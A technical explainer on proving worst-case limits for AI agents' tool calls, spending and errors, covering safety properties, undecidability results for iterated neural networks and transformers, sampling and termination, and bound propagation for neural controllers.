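# Proving limits on the resource use and errors of AI agents across all runs

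## What it means to bound a total on every run

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks an action and receives the result. Every action uses resources such as tool calls, tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and price text), electricity and money, and some actions are mistakes. Developers commonly estimate the total resource use and number of mistakes in a run from tests, which give an average and the worst case so far. A proved bound on every run is stronger, because the total does not exceed it on any run the proof's assumptions allow, however unlikely the run. Most methods for finding such bounds come from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs, and some come from control theory and learning theory.

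### Runs and running totals

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model, a set of tools and a set of instructions. Ordinary software called the harness sends the model the instructions and the history so far, then inspects the output. If the output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result (the observation) to the history and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Running agents* documents the same cycle. The cycle normally ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. In an example from Anthropic, an agent repairs failing software tests in four turns, three with tool calls and one with a closing message. The developer can cap the number of turns or the spending. Without a cap, the cycle continues until the model stops requesting tools.

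*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team found out from a $47,000 bill.

Take a customer-refund agent as a running example. It can look up an order, read the refund policy, ask a payment service to issue a refund, and pass the case to a human. One customer request starts one run. The operator wants three limits to hold on each run:

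- at most 40 tool calls;
- at most 2 dollars in charges for the model and the tools (the money refunded to the customer is separate);
- at most 3 rejected refunds, meaning refund requests that the payment service declines.

A run is one complete execution, including every model output, tool result and outside event that occurred in it. It may be infinite. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat every execution as an infinite sequence of states. If an execution stops, its final state repeats forever, so finite and infinite runs have the same form.

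Each step t has a cost cₜ that is zero or more. The running total after t steps is Cₜ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ, and the total C of the run is the limit of these sums, which may be infinite. Since no cost is negative, the running total never goes down.

The analyst chooses what counts as a cost. If cₜ is 1 when step t is a tool call and 0 otherwise, C is the number of tool calls. The same definitions apply if cₜ is the number of tokens used, joules drawn or errors made at step t. Ben-Amram and Hamilton (2019), in *Tight Polynomial Worst-Case Bounds for Loop Programs*, call this family of problems the countable resource problem. It covers basic steps, calls to particular functions, input and output operations, and energy, as long as the program can explicitly track the resource. An agent usually needs limits on several totals at once. One sample budget from Ye and Tan allows 100,000 tokens, 50 calls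 to outside services, 10 iterations and 5 dollars.

A limit should specify whether reaching it exactly counts as a violation. Ye and Tan define compliance as consumption at or below the budget, but their rule declares a contract violated as soon as consumption equals the budget. With a budget of 50 calls, an agent that makes exactly 50 therefore both complies and violates. The refund agent in this report may make a 40th tool call but not a 41st.

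### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the order database fails on half of all lookups, independently each time, and the refund agent retries until a lookup succeeds. One lookup suffices with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, and so on. Four different claims about the number of calls, C, come apart here:

| Claim | In symbols | Retry without a cap | Retry with a cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
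| Bound on every run | C ≤ B on every run | False for every B | True for B = 40 |
| Almost-sure finiteness | P(C < ∞) = 1 | True | True |
| Bound with probability at least 1 − δ | P(C ≤ B) ≥ 1 − δ | True for B = 7, δ = 0.01 | True for B = 7, δ = 0.01 |
| Bound on the average | E[C] ≤ B | True for B = 2 | True for B = 2 |

The uncapped loop ends almost surely, meaning with probability 1, because the run on which every lookup fails has probability zero. That run still exists, and its total is infinite. Runs that end also rule out any fixed limit B, because more than B calls occur with probability 1 in 2ᴮ, which is about one in 1.1 trillion for B = 40.

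Database failures are not independent coin tosses, because every retry fails during an outage. The average of 2 and the 99 percent figure both assume that they are, so neither can be relied on. The cap of 40 still holds, because its proof doesn't use the probability of failure. If failures were independent coin tosses, the difference between a one-in-a-trillion chance and never would hardly be worth a proof. A capped agent will, however, give up on some runs where the next attempt would have worked.

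For some systems, only the weaker claims hold. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) develop probability bounds for systems where no guarantee can cover every run or hold with probability 1. One of their examples is a counter that rises by one with probability 0.51, falls by one with probability 0.49, and stops at zero. Starting from 10, it reaches zero with probability (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.67. If the counter represents the number of subtasks an agent still has to finish, roughly one run in three never ends.

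If the two probabilities are equal, the counter reaches zero almost surely, but the expected number of steps is infinite. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, use this random walk to separate programs that stop with probability 1 from programs whose expected running time is also finite. They call an almost-surely terminating program "bounded" if a single limit on its *expected* running time holds whatever choices the environment makes. The uncapped retry loop is bounded in that sense, with an expected length of 2, but there is no maximum length that all its runs stay within.

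A bound B on every run implies the other properties in the table: the total is finite, the average is at most B, and the probability of staying within B is 1. None of these implies a bound on every run. An average does limit the tail somewhat, because by Markov's inequality a non-negative total with mean μ reaches μ/δ with probability at most δ. For the retry loop, this guarantees fewer than 200 calls with 99 percent probability, although 7 calls are actually enough for that probability. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (2016) deals with sharper limits called concentration bounds, under which the probability that a program is still running shrinks exponentially beyond some point. Even so, a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, for one fixed δ, doesn't limit the total on the remaining fraction δ of runs.

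A budget theorem for agents may limit the total on every run or only the expected total. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that an agent and its sub-agents together stay within a budget B. When random sampling makes token counts vary and the cost assumption holds only in expectation, the theorem bounds only the expected total. The paper then uses a cap of 50 steps and a figure of 6,000 tokens per step to show that the probability of exceeding the budget by B or more is at most exp(−2B²/(50 × 6,000²)). This limit is about 1 in 67,000 for a budget of 100,000 tokens, but 0.64 for a budget of 20,000, which is too high to be reassuring. If the software enforces 6,000 tokens as a hard cap on each step (the paper calls the number empirical), every run uses at most 50 × 6,000 = 300,000 tokens.

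### Why a fixed limit is a safety property

A requirement is a safety property if every violation happens within finitely many steps and nothing later in the run can undo it. In Alpern and Schneider's formal definition, if a run violates the property, then some finite beginning of the run has no continuation that satisfies it.

"Never more than 40 tool calls" is a safety property. A run that breaks the limit contains a 41st call, and since the running total never goes down, nothing the agent does afterward can undo the violation. No finite observation can refute the claim that the total is finite, because an agent that has made a million calls might still stop. Alpern and Schneider call such requirements liveness properties, because every partial execution can still be continued in a way that satisfies them.

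Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain the difference between bounding a maximum and bounding a long-run average with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which watches a run one observation at a time and discards hypotheses that have become impossible. The monitor discards a false claim that the longest response time is at most v after finitely many observations. It can never discard a claim about the long-run average response time, because later response times can always bring the average back in line with the claim.

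"Some limit exists" can also mean, more strongly, that one unknown number B covers all runs. Suppose a customer pastes in n order numbers and the agent looks up each one. Every run ends after n calls, but no B works for every n. A single run with a finite total cannot show that the stronger claim is false, because the claim concerns the whole set of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies requirements of this type. In its example, a mean response time below one second *within each execution* is a condition on single runs, but a mean below one second *over all executions* is not, because fast runs can offset slow ones. For the same reason, a bound on an agent's average resource use does not guarantee that any one customer's run stays within that bound.

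Safety and liveness properties also need different kinds of proof. To prove a safety property, it is enough to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving a liveness property requires a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. Naming the number 40 therefore makes the task more definite, because the proof now needs an invariant which implies that the count is at most 40.

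### Adding a counter to the state

Most verification methods work on states, but the running total depends on a run's history. Adding a variable that starts at zero and increases by cₜ at each step makes the total part of the state. If we call a state bad when the variable exceeds B, the limit holds on every run exactly when no run reaches a bad state. Ben-Amram and Hamilton add an accumulator variable to the program for this purpose. Henzinger's slides, *The Quest for Average Response Time*, give a small example in which a monitor sets a counter to zero at each request, adds one at each clock tick, and checks the value against 3.

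The refund agent's counters are small. Tool calls run from 0 to 40, spending from 0 to 200 cents, and rejected refunds from 0 to 3, which makes 41 × 201 × 4 = 32,964 combinations within the limits. One extra bad state can represent every combination that exceeds a limit. The counter combinations multiply the number of other states in the system. Charges for single model calls can be fractions of a cent, so the counter must either round every charge up or use a finer unit. Rounding down would make the method unsound, meaning it could certify a bound that the real spending exceeds.

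No algorithm can decide for every program whether a bad state is reachable. But a proof about a particular program can use an over-approximation instead of the exact set of reachable states. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, so if it contains no bad state, the program can never reach one.

### Resources come with a meter, errors need a rule

The harness can count its own tool calls exactly before they happen, but *Token Budgets* (2026) points out that the provider's tokenizer and price list determine the dollar cost of a model call only after the call. A harness that checks the cost only then can detect that the refund agent has spent more than 2 dollars but cannot prevent it, so it has to set aside an upper estimate of the cost before each call.

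Errors have no built-in meter, so a bound on them needs a rule for which steps count, and it applies only to the steps that the rule flags. For the refund agent, a step counts as an error when the payment service declines the request. If the agent issues a refund it should have denied and the service pays it, the count doesn't rise, so the agent could issue ten of those without breaking its limit of 3. Rules that recognise subtler errors are hard to write. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove limits on what an agent's actions can do to outside systems, but leave properties of content such as truthfulness out of scope.

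A limit on errors can also take two forms. "At most 3 rejected refunds" is a lifetime count, so after the third rejection the agent may not make another refund request that could be rejected in that run. The other form is "at most m errors in any K consecutive steps". Engineers of real-time control systems use it for tasks that may miss an occasional deadline, and they call such systems weakly hard. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for checking the safety of these systems, uses this (m, K) constraint. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) lists it with three related constraints: at least h successes in every window of K steps, at most m misses in a row, and at least h successes in a row.

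The window form limits how densely errors occur but not their total. A limit of three rejections in any ten consecutive refund requests permits 300 in a thousand requests, and infinitely many on an infinite run. It is still a safety property, because a violation is detectable as soon as the bad window is complete. The counter construction also works, but the state must now record the positions of the recent errors. There are 176 ways to place at most three rejections among the last ten requests, whereas a lifetime count of at most three has only four possible values.

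### Whether to reason about the network

A neural network produces the tool requests, so a proof must either reason about that network or assume nothing about it.

Reasoning about the network means showing that no customer message, database reply or sequence of earlier events leads it to request a 41st tool call. Such a proof would be valuable because it could show that the refund agent finishes its work within the limit. Moon and Varshney doubt that this approach can give guarantees for all cases. In their ranking, red-teaming and interpretability give only empirical guarantees, alignment training gives at best a guarantee for an assumed distribution of inputs, and any guarantee from a method that acts on the model depends on what the model has learned.

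Proofs that bound a total on every run treat the model as unconstrained, free to return any action of the permitted type at every step. An unconstrained refund agent might request refunds forever, so if the limit is 40 calls, the harness has to refuse the 41st whatever the model returns. The resulting bound holds for a confused model, a hostile one or a later replacement, provided that every tool call passes through the harness. It does not guarantee that the customer's case is settled by the time the calls run out.

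## Why a bound cannot in general be proved from the network alone

A trained network is a fixed formula, and anyone who has its weights can compute its output for any input. For a small network that runs once, bounds can be proved from the weights alone. It is much harder to prove that the refund agent never requests a 41st tool call, because an agent's network runs repeatedly on its own output. If nothing limits the number of repetitions, no method can prove such a bound in every case where it is true.

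### One pass through a network

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. Theorists most often study ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The standard verification question, called reachability, is whether any input in one given set produces an output in another. For the refund agent, an analyst might describe a set of customer messages and ask whether any of them makes the model request a refund. If none does, the model cannot request a refund in a single pass on any message in that set.

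Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks, fixing gaps in earlier proofs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

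For a ReLU network, the evidence can be a list showing which ReLUs pass their value on and which return zero. With such a list, the network becomes a linear formula, and linear programming can solve the problem quickly. But a network with 20 ReLUs has about a million possible lists, and one with 100 has more than 10³⁰. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem remains NP-complete even with a single hidden layer and a single output number. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

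Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) showed in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an exact algorithm for verifying networks with smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, exists only if one also exists for a problem about the exponential function that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. That problem was still open at the time. Allowing a small error tolerance avoids Tarski's problem, but verification is then NP-complete again.

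### Repeating a small network

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study what happens when a network's output becomes its next input. Their network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four numbers in the same range. It uses ReLU and has width 4, meaning at most four units in any layer. It receives nothing from outside after the start. The question is whether some starting point in a given box ever leads into a target box, and the difficulty depends on the step limit:

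| Step limit | Difficulty | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete | A computer can check a proposed violation in polynomial time, but finding one may take exponential time |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete | Even checking a proposed violation may take exponential time |
| None | Undecidable | No algorithm answers correctly for every network |

A limit of one million takes a million marks to write in unary notation but only 20 digits in binary. This matters because complexity theory compares an algorithm's running time with the length of the problem's description. With a unary limit, the number of steps never exceeds the length of the description, so replaying a proposed violation is quick, whereas each extra digit in a binary limit doubles the number of steps.

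NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP. The evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long, and checking it may take exponential time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP. The binary case is in this class because the starting point can be chosen freely. It can encode an exponentially long input, and an algorithm has to find the right one. If the starting point were fixed, a computer could simulate all the steps, which would take exponential time but involve no search.

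Making the network narrower therefore doesn't make repeated use easy to analyse. Bournez and colleagues report that verification takes polynomial time at width 1 and leave width 2 as an open problem.

### How four numbers imitate a computer

The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states, an unlimited tape of symbols, and a head that reads one cell at a time, overwrites it and moves left or right. Turing machines can carry out any algorithm. Turing showed that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given Turing machine eventually halts. If networks can imitate all Turing machines, a general method for predicting what networks do would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

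The first of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head. The second stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. The third is scratch space, and the fourth is an error flag.

Storing a tape in one number takes some care. Binary digits don't work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, so two different tapes would coincide. Reading the first binary digit also requires a sudden jump at 1/2, and ReLU networks can compute only continuous functions. Bournez and colleagues instead use base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, an idea that goes back to work by Siegelmann and Sontag in 1991. Digit 1 stands for the tape symbol 0, and digit 3 for the symbol 1. Numbers that begin with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and numbers that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. In the gap, a continuous function has room to climb from one answer to the other:

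d(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8·ReLU(x − 3/4)

This formula returns the leading digit, and 4x − d(x) removes it. For example, the tape 1, 0, 1 becomes the base-4 digits 3, 1, 3, which represent 55/64. The formula gives d = 3, and 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, whose digits are 1, 3. The network has read one symbol and moved along the tape. Similar formulas write a symbol and change the internal state.

The imitation must be exact because each shift multiplies a number by 4. An error of ε grows to about 4ᵏε after k shifts, so an approximate construction would fail on long runs.

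Verification covers whole boxes of starting points, and almost no point in a box encodes a valid tape. From an invalid point, the network might reach the target box for reasons unrelated to the Turing machine. The fourth number prevents this. Before each step, a small part of the network checks whether the leading digits are 1 or 3 and whether the internal state is valid. If a check fails, the fourth number rises above zero and stays above it, so the run can never reach the target box, which requires that number to be zero. For example, if the first number starts at 1/8, its leading digit is 0, and the fourth number immediately jumps to 1/2.

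The construction also works for a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from a description on its tape. So the problem is undecidable even for a single network of width 4 with fixed weights, where only the starting point varies.

### From reachability to counts

Suppose the agent makes a tool call whenever the network's state enters a certain region. Any Turing machine can be modified so that the network simulating it enters that region 41 times after the original machine would have halted, and never before. The claim "at most 40 calls on every run" is then true exactly when the original machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide such claims for all networks would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The argument needs only one starting point, so such claims are undecidable even for agents that have only one possible run.

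Showing that some run breaks the limit is easier than showing that every run respects it. A search that tries more and more starting points for more and more steps will eventually find a run that breaks the limit if there is one, but will never end if there isn't. Bournez and colleagues show that the search needs to cover only points with rational coordinates, because if any point leads to the target, a rational one does too.

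No sound method can eventually produce a certificate for every network that respects the limit. Running such a method alongside a search for violations would settle every case, because one of the two would have to finish, and this would again decide the halting problem. Therefore, for any sound formal proof system whose proofs a computer can check, some networks respect the limit but have no proof of this in the system.

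A bound can still be proved for some networks. For example, if a network always returns zero, a one-line proof shows that it never requests a call. But Bournez and colleagues prove that, without a step limit, even estimating the worst output over all runs to within any fixed margin below 1/4 is undecidable.

Agents make the proof harder still, because new input arrives at every step and the proof must cover everything that customers and databases might send. A bound on errors also needs a mathematically exact rule for which steps count as errors. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) remarks that if people could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog, they probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise one.

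### Real machines have finite memory

No real computer has an unlimited tape, so the undecidability theorem does not strictly apply to any physical machine. A 32-bit fraction has room for only 16 base-4 digits, so a network that stores its numbers this way can simulate a machine with at most 16 tape cells on each side of the head. A deterministic system with S possible states must repeat a state within S steps and then cycle. In principle, an analyst could follow the system from every starting state until a state repeats and find the exact number of calls.

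S is enormous. Four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would take about ten trillion years. For a language model, the state includes the text in its context, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. If the agent can write files, the contents of the disk are also part of the state.

A clever method doesn't have to visit states one by one, so large numbers alone do not prove that the task is hopeless. Complexity results give a better idea of what clever methods can do, and some of them concern transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied encoders, which read a text and return a single number. They asked whether any text makes a given encoder return 1. Their results follow much the same pattern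 as those for repeated ReLU networks, with the length of the text in place of the number of steps:

- With no limit on the text's length, the question is undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists commonly study. It stays undecidable if the numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the length.
- With a maximum length, it is NP-complete if the maximum is in unary and NEXP-complete if it is in binary.
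- If the encoder uses a fixed number of bits for each value, the question is decidable for texts of any length, but NEXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXP.

The fixed-bit case makes the finite-memory reply precise. Finite precision makes an algorithm possible, but no algorithm can be fast on all such encoders. This is a worst-case result, so a particular trained model might be easier to analyze, but we cannot simply assume that for large language models.

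Bounds are even harder to prove for models that generate text. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, point out that when transformers can write out intermediate steps, they become Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any algorithm. They instead verify programs in a simpler substitute, C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting that researchers have found captures much of what transformers can learn. They translate these programs into a language for embedded control software, for which good automatic checkers exist. On each of their benchmarks, learning a program from examples and verifying it together took at most 300 seconds. Even for C-RASP, some basic questions are undecidable, so the checker cannot succeed on every program. A proof about a program also applies to a trained transformer only if the two behave alike.

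### Sampling makes every string possible

So far, each input has led to one output, but a language model normally chooses its next token at random. It computes a score sᵥ for every token v in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns each score into a probability by dividing exp(sᵥ) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. Every finite string therefore has a positive probability in every context, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) state in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*.

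A bound on every run must cover every output the model can produce, however unlikely. Suppose the harness samples from the softmax probabilities unchanged and cuts each output off at 4,000 tokens. The model can then output any string up to that length, including a well-formed request for a 41st order lookup. Training cannot rule out that request, because training changes the scores and softmax gives every finite score a probability above zero. Treating the model as unconstrained is therefore exactly right for this kind of sampling.

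Some of these strings are extremely unlikely. If a tool request takes 30 tokens and each has a probability of at least one in ten billion, the request is guaranteed only a probability of at least 10⁻³⁰⁰. To dismiss an event as that improbable, an analyst has to show that the request really is that unlikely in every context, including one in which a hostile customer has asked for it. The result would still be only a bound on the request's probability.

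Two practical details weaken the argument. Computers round extremely small probabilities to zero, so some strings do become impossible. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens on purpose:

- top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens;
- nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold;
- greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

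With these methods, the set of possible outputs depends on the weights, so the hard verification questions apply again. The methods can also discard the token that ends the output.

### Outputs that end and outputs that do not

A model ends its output by choosing a special stop token. Suppose this token has a probability of at least p at every step, whatever came before. The output exceeds n tokens, counting the stop token, only if the model gets through n steps without choosing it, and the chance of that is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, the average length is at most 1,000 tokens, and the chance of exceeding 10,000 is at most about 1 in 22,000. As n grows, (1 − p)ⁿ goes to zero, so the output ends with probability 1. But as with the uncapped retry loop, no fixed limit holds on every run, because softmax also gives every *other* token a positive probability and the model can always continue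 for one more step.

Welleck and colleagues prove that a suitable p exists whenever the network's internal values stay within fixed limits, which common design features ensure. But the p from such a proof can be too small to be useful. If all scores lie between −20 and 20 and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the guaranteed stop probability is only about 4 × 10⁻²³, which limits the average length to around 2 × 10²² tokens.

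If no such p exists, the output may never end. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for a model to be "tight", meaning that its output ends almost surely. The condition uses the probability of stopping at step t, given that the output has not stopped earlier. A model is tight if and only if this probability equals 1 at some step or the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) also gives a simpler test, which needs only a lower limit on the stop probability that depends on the length of the text and not on its content.

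Two small recurrent networks from Du and colleagues show that whether an output is almost sure to end can depend on how fast the probability of stopping shrinks. (A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries an internal state forward.) In the first network, the probability of stopping after t tokens is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which is never zero but shrinks so fast that only about 70 percent of outputs ever end. In the second, the probability of stopping at step t is 1/(t + 1), which also goes to zero, but slowly enough that the output ends almost surely. The chance that the second network is still running after n steps is 1/(n + 1), so the expected length of its output is infinite, as it is for the evenly balanced random walk in the previous section.

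Du and colleagues also prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight, meaning that its output ends almost surely. For recurrent networks with ReLU, however, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) had already shown in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that no algorithm can decide whether the output ends almost surely. Their network simulates a computation while it generates text. If the computation never halts, the stop probability drops sharply and fewer than 15 percent of outputs end. If it halts, the stop probability starts to rise and the output ends almost surely. Deciding which case holds would mean deciding whether the computation halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

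The theorem on transformers covers sampling from the full set of probabilities. Welleck and colleagues construct a recurrent network that ends almost surely under full sampling but always ranks the stop token last, so a decoding method that excludes even just the lowest-ranked token will never stop. When they tested trained recurrent networks with full sampling, no output reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. With greedy decoding, about 12 percent of outputs from the simpler type of network reached that length. A 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, also with greedy decoding, hit a 500-token limit in 38 percent of cases.

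Those models are small and old, but newer models also loop. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), looping became less severe as models and training data improved, then became severe again with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. The paper suggests that this happens because the training examples contain cycles of backtracking and reflection. Experiments can observe such loops only up to a cap on output length. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) labels an output as a persistent loop if it keeps repeating the same content until it reaches this cap. A finite experiment cannot rule out that the output would have stopped at some point after the cap.

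### What remains provable

The undecidability theorems apply only when the number of steps or the length of text is unlimited. For a ReLU network that runs for a fixed number of steps, whether a bound holds is decidable, and verification tools can check it for networks of moderate size. If the refund agent's controller were a small network that ran for at most 40 steps, it might well be possible to prove a bound from its weights.

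Restricting the network can help too. The network that imitates a Turing machine multiplies by 4 at each shift, which brings digits from far down the tape to the front. A network that never increases the distance between two states cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases disappear for such networks. They also suggest looking at the number of ReLUs that can switch between passing a value on and returning zero, since it largely determines how long verification tools take in practice. They note that their worst-case theorems don't explain how those tools perform on trained networks.

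A designer can build a length limit into a language model. Welleck and colleagues replaced the final layer with one that makes the stop token more probable at every step. By step t, that probability is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, where the designer chooses ε. Under greedy decoding, the output must end once the probability passes 1/2, which happens by step 693 if ε is 0.001. This bound holds for every greedy run and can be proved from the network's design. For GPT-2 they used ε = 0.0025, which forces a stop by step 277, and the share of outputs that hit the 500-token limit fell from 38 percent to zero. But the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose from 20.9 to 27.3. Ordinary sampling removes the limit, because the other tokens keep a positive probability. The limit also applies only to a single output, so an agent could still call the model indefinitely.

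For the number of calls, a limit that the harness enforces avoids all these difficulties, because its proof involves none of the model's weights.

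## Computing the worst case for finite models and fixed horizons

If an agent and its environment together have a moderate number of states, a computer can find the exact maximum number of errors. It can also bound the total resource use when a small neural network controls a machine for a fixed number of steps.

### Cycles and longest paths

A finite model of an agent and its environment can be drawn as a graph, with a node for every state the two can be in together and an arrow for every possible step between states. Each arrow is labeled with the number of errors the agent makes in that step. A run is then a walk along the arrows from the starting state.

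The number of errors is bounded exactly when no reachable cycle contains an error. If a reachable cycle does contain one, a run can repeat it any number of times and add at least one error each time. Otherwise, no run can use an arrow with an error twice, because the walk from that arrow back to itself would be a cycle containing an error. The total then cannot exceed the sum of all the labels.

Here is a version of the refund agent with five states, in which an error is a rejected refund:

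| State | Steps without an error | Steps with an error | Most errors still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Look something up and stay; go to First request | None | 2 |
| First request | Approved: go to Closed | Rejected: go to Correct | 2 |
| Correct | Look something up and stay; go to Second request | None | 1 |
| Second request | Approved: go to Closed | Rejected: a human takes over, go to Closed | 1 |
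| Closed | Stay | None | 0 |

The only cycles are the three "stay" loops, and none of them contains an error, so a bound exists. The last column gives its value, computed backwards from Closed. A second request can add one error before the case closes, so its entry is 1. A first request can add one error and then lead to Correct, whose entry is 1, so the first request's entry is 2. The agent therefore never has more than two refunds rejected, which is within the operator's limit of three.

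Cycles in larger graphs can pass through many states. An algorithm handles them by merging all states that can reach one another into a single node. The merged graph has no cycles apart from loops that add no errors, so one backward pass finds the path with the most errors. The running time is proportional to the number of states and arrows. Unlike the counter construction from the first section, which needs a proposed limit, this method computes the smallest limit that holds.

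Changing one arrow can remove the bound on rejections. If a second rejection led back to Correct, the agent could alternate between Correct and Second request forever, with a new rejection each time. Tool calls are unbounded even in the original graph, because the agent can keep looking things up. Analysts therefore have to repeat the test for each quantity they want to bound.

Automata theory has the same test. Bollig describes Büchi automata, which are finite graphs that accept an infinite run if it visits a marked state infinitely often. An algorithm can decide, in time linear in the number of states and transitions, whether such an automaton accepts any run. If the marked states are the errors, the automaton accepts nothing exactly when every run has finitely many errors. Because the graph is finite, a single bound then holds for all runs. A run with more error steps than the graph has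 error arrows would have to repeat one of those arrows, which would put an error on a cycle that a run could follow forever.

All of this assumes the graph contains every step that can really happen. If the payment service can reverse an approval a day later and the graph has no arrow for that, the bound of two may be wrong.

### A neural controller over a fixed number of steps

A machine's position, speed or temperature can take infinitely many values, so its states don't form a finite graph. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) distinguishes open-loop verification, which examines a network alone, from closed-loop verification, which examines it together with the system it controls and is often harder. One closed-loop strategy is to unroll the loop. For a horizon of k steps, the analyst chains together k copies of the network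 and of the equations for the environment, producing one long formula without a loop.

The running total Cₜ becomes an extra variable in this formula, and the task is to find out how large Cₖ can get.

Suppose a network consisting of a single ReLU cools a room. Let x be the room's temperature in degrees above target, with a starting value x₀ in [−1, 1]. In the first step, the network uses u₁ = ReLU(x₀) units of energy. Each unit cools the room by half a degree, so x₁ = x₀ − u₁/2. The second step follows the same rules. The worst case is the largest possible value of u₁ + u₂, the total energy used in the two steps.

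The simplest method, interval propagation, keeps a guaranteed lower and upper limit for every quantity:

- **Step 1.** Since x₀ is at most 1, u₁ lies in [0, 1]. The lowest value of x₁ is −1 − 1/2 = −1.5, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.
- **Step 2.** Since x₁ is at most 1, u₂ also lies in [0, 1]. The lowest value of x₂ is −1.5 − 1/2 = −2, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1. The total C₂ = u₁ + u₂ is at most 2.

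The true ranges are smaller. A cold room stays at the same temperature because the controller does nothing, while a warm room's temperature moves halfway to the target at each step.

| Quantity | Interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| x₁ | −1.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 |
| x₂ | −2 to 1 | −1 to 0.25 |
| C₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 |

The intervals are sound but too wide, and they grow while the true range shrinks, because they are computed as if u₁ and x₀ were unrelated. The value −1.5 combines the coldest start with the strongest cooling, although the controller never cools a cold room. Over 40 steps, the intervals give an energy bound of 40 units, but the true maximum is just under 2.

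### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies in [l, h] with l < 0 < h, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, u₁ is therefore at most (x₀ + 1)/2 and, with α = 1, at least x₀. Substituting these lines into x₁ = x₀ − u₁/2 gives

(3x₀ − 1)/4 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₀/2,

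so x₁ lies between −1 and 0.5, which is its true range. On that range, u₂ is at most (x₁ + 1)/3, and the total satisfies

C₂ = u₁ + u₂ ≤ u₁ + (x₀ − u₁/2 + 1)/3 ≤ 3(x₀ + 1)/4 ≤ 1.5.

This is the exact maximum. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but a bad choice makes it looser. With α = 0, the upper limit on x₁ would be 1, as it was with intervals.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verification tool α,β-CROWN automates this calculation. The tool works backwards from the output, replacing one operation at a time with its linear bounds, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. It can also adjust the values of α by gradient methods. The tutorial treats the total cost over a horizon as a single formula, as above, but its example searches for the actions that minimise the cost.

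Linear bounds are sometimes loose. Suppose a fan's power is v = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2), where x again lies in [−1, 1]. The power rises until the room is half a degree too warm and then falls back to zero, so its maximum is 0.5. Intervals give an upper bound of 1, and the best linear bound is 0.75.

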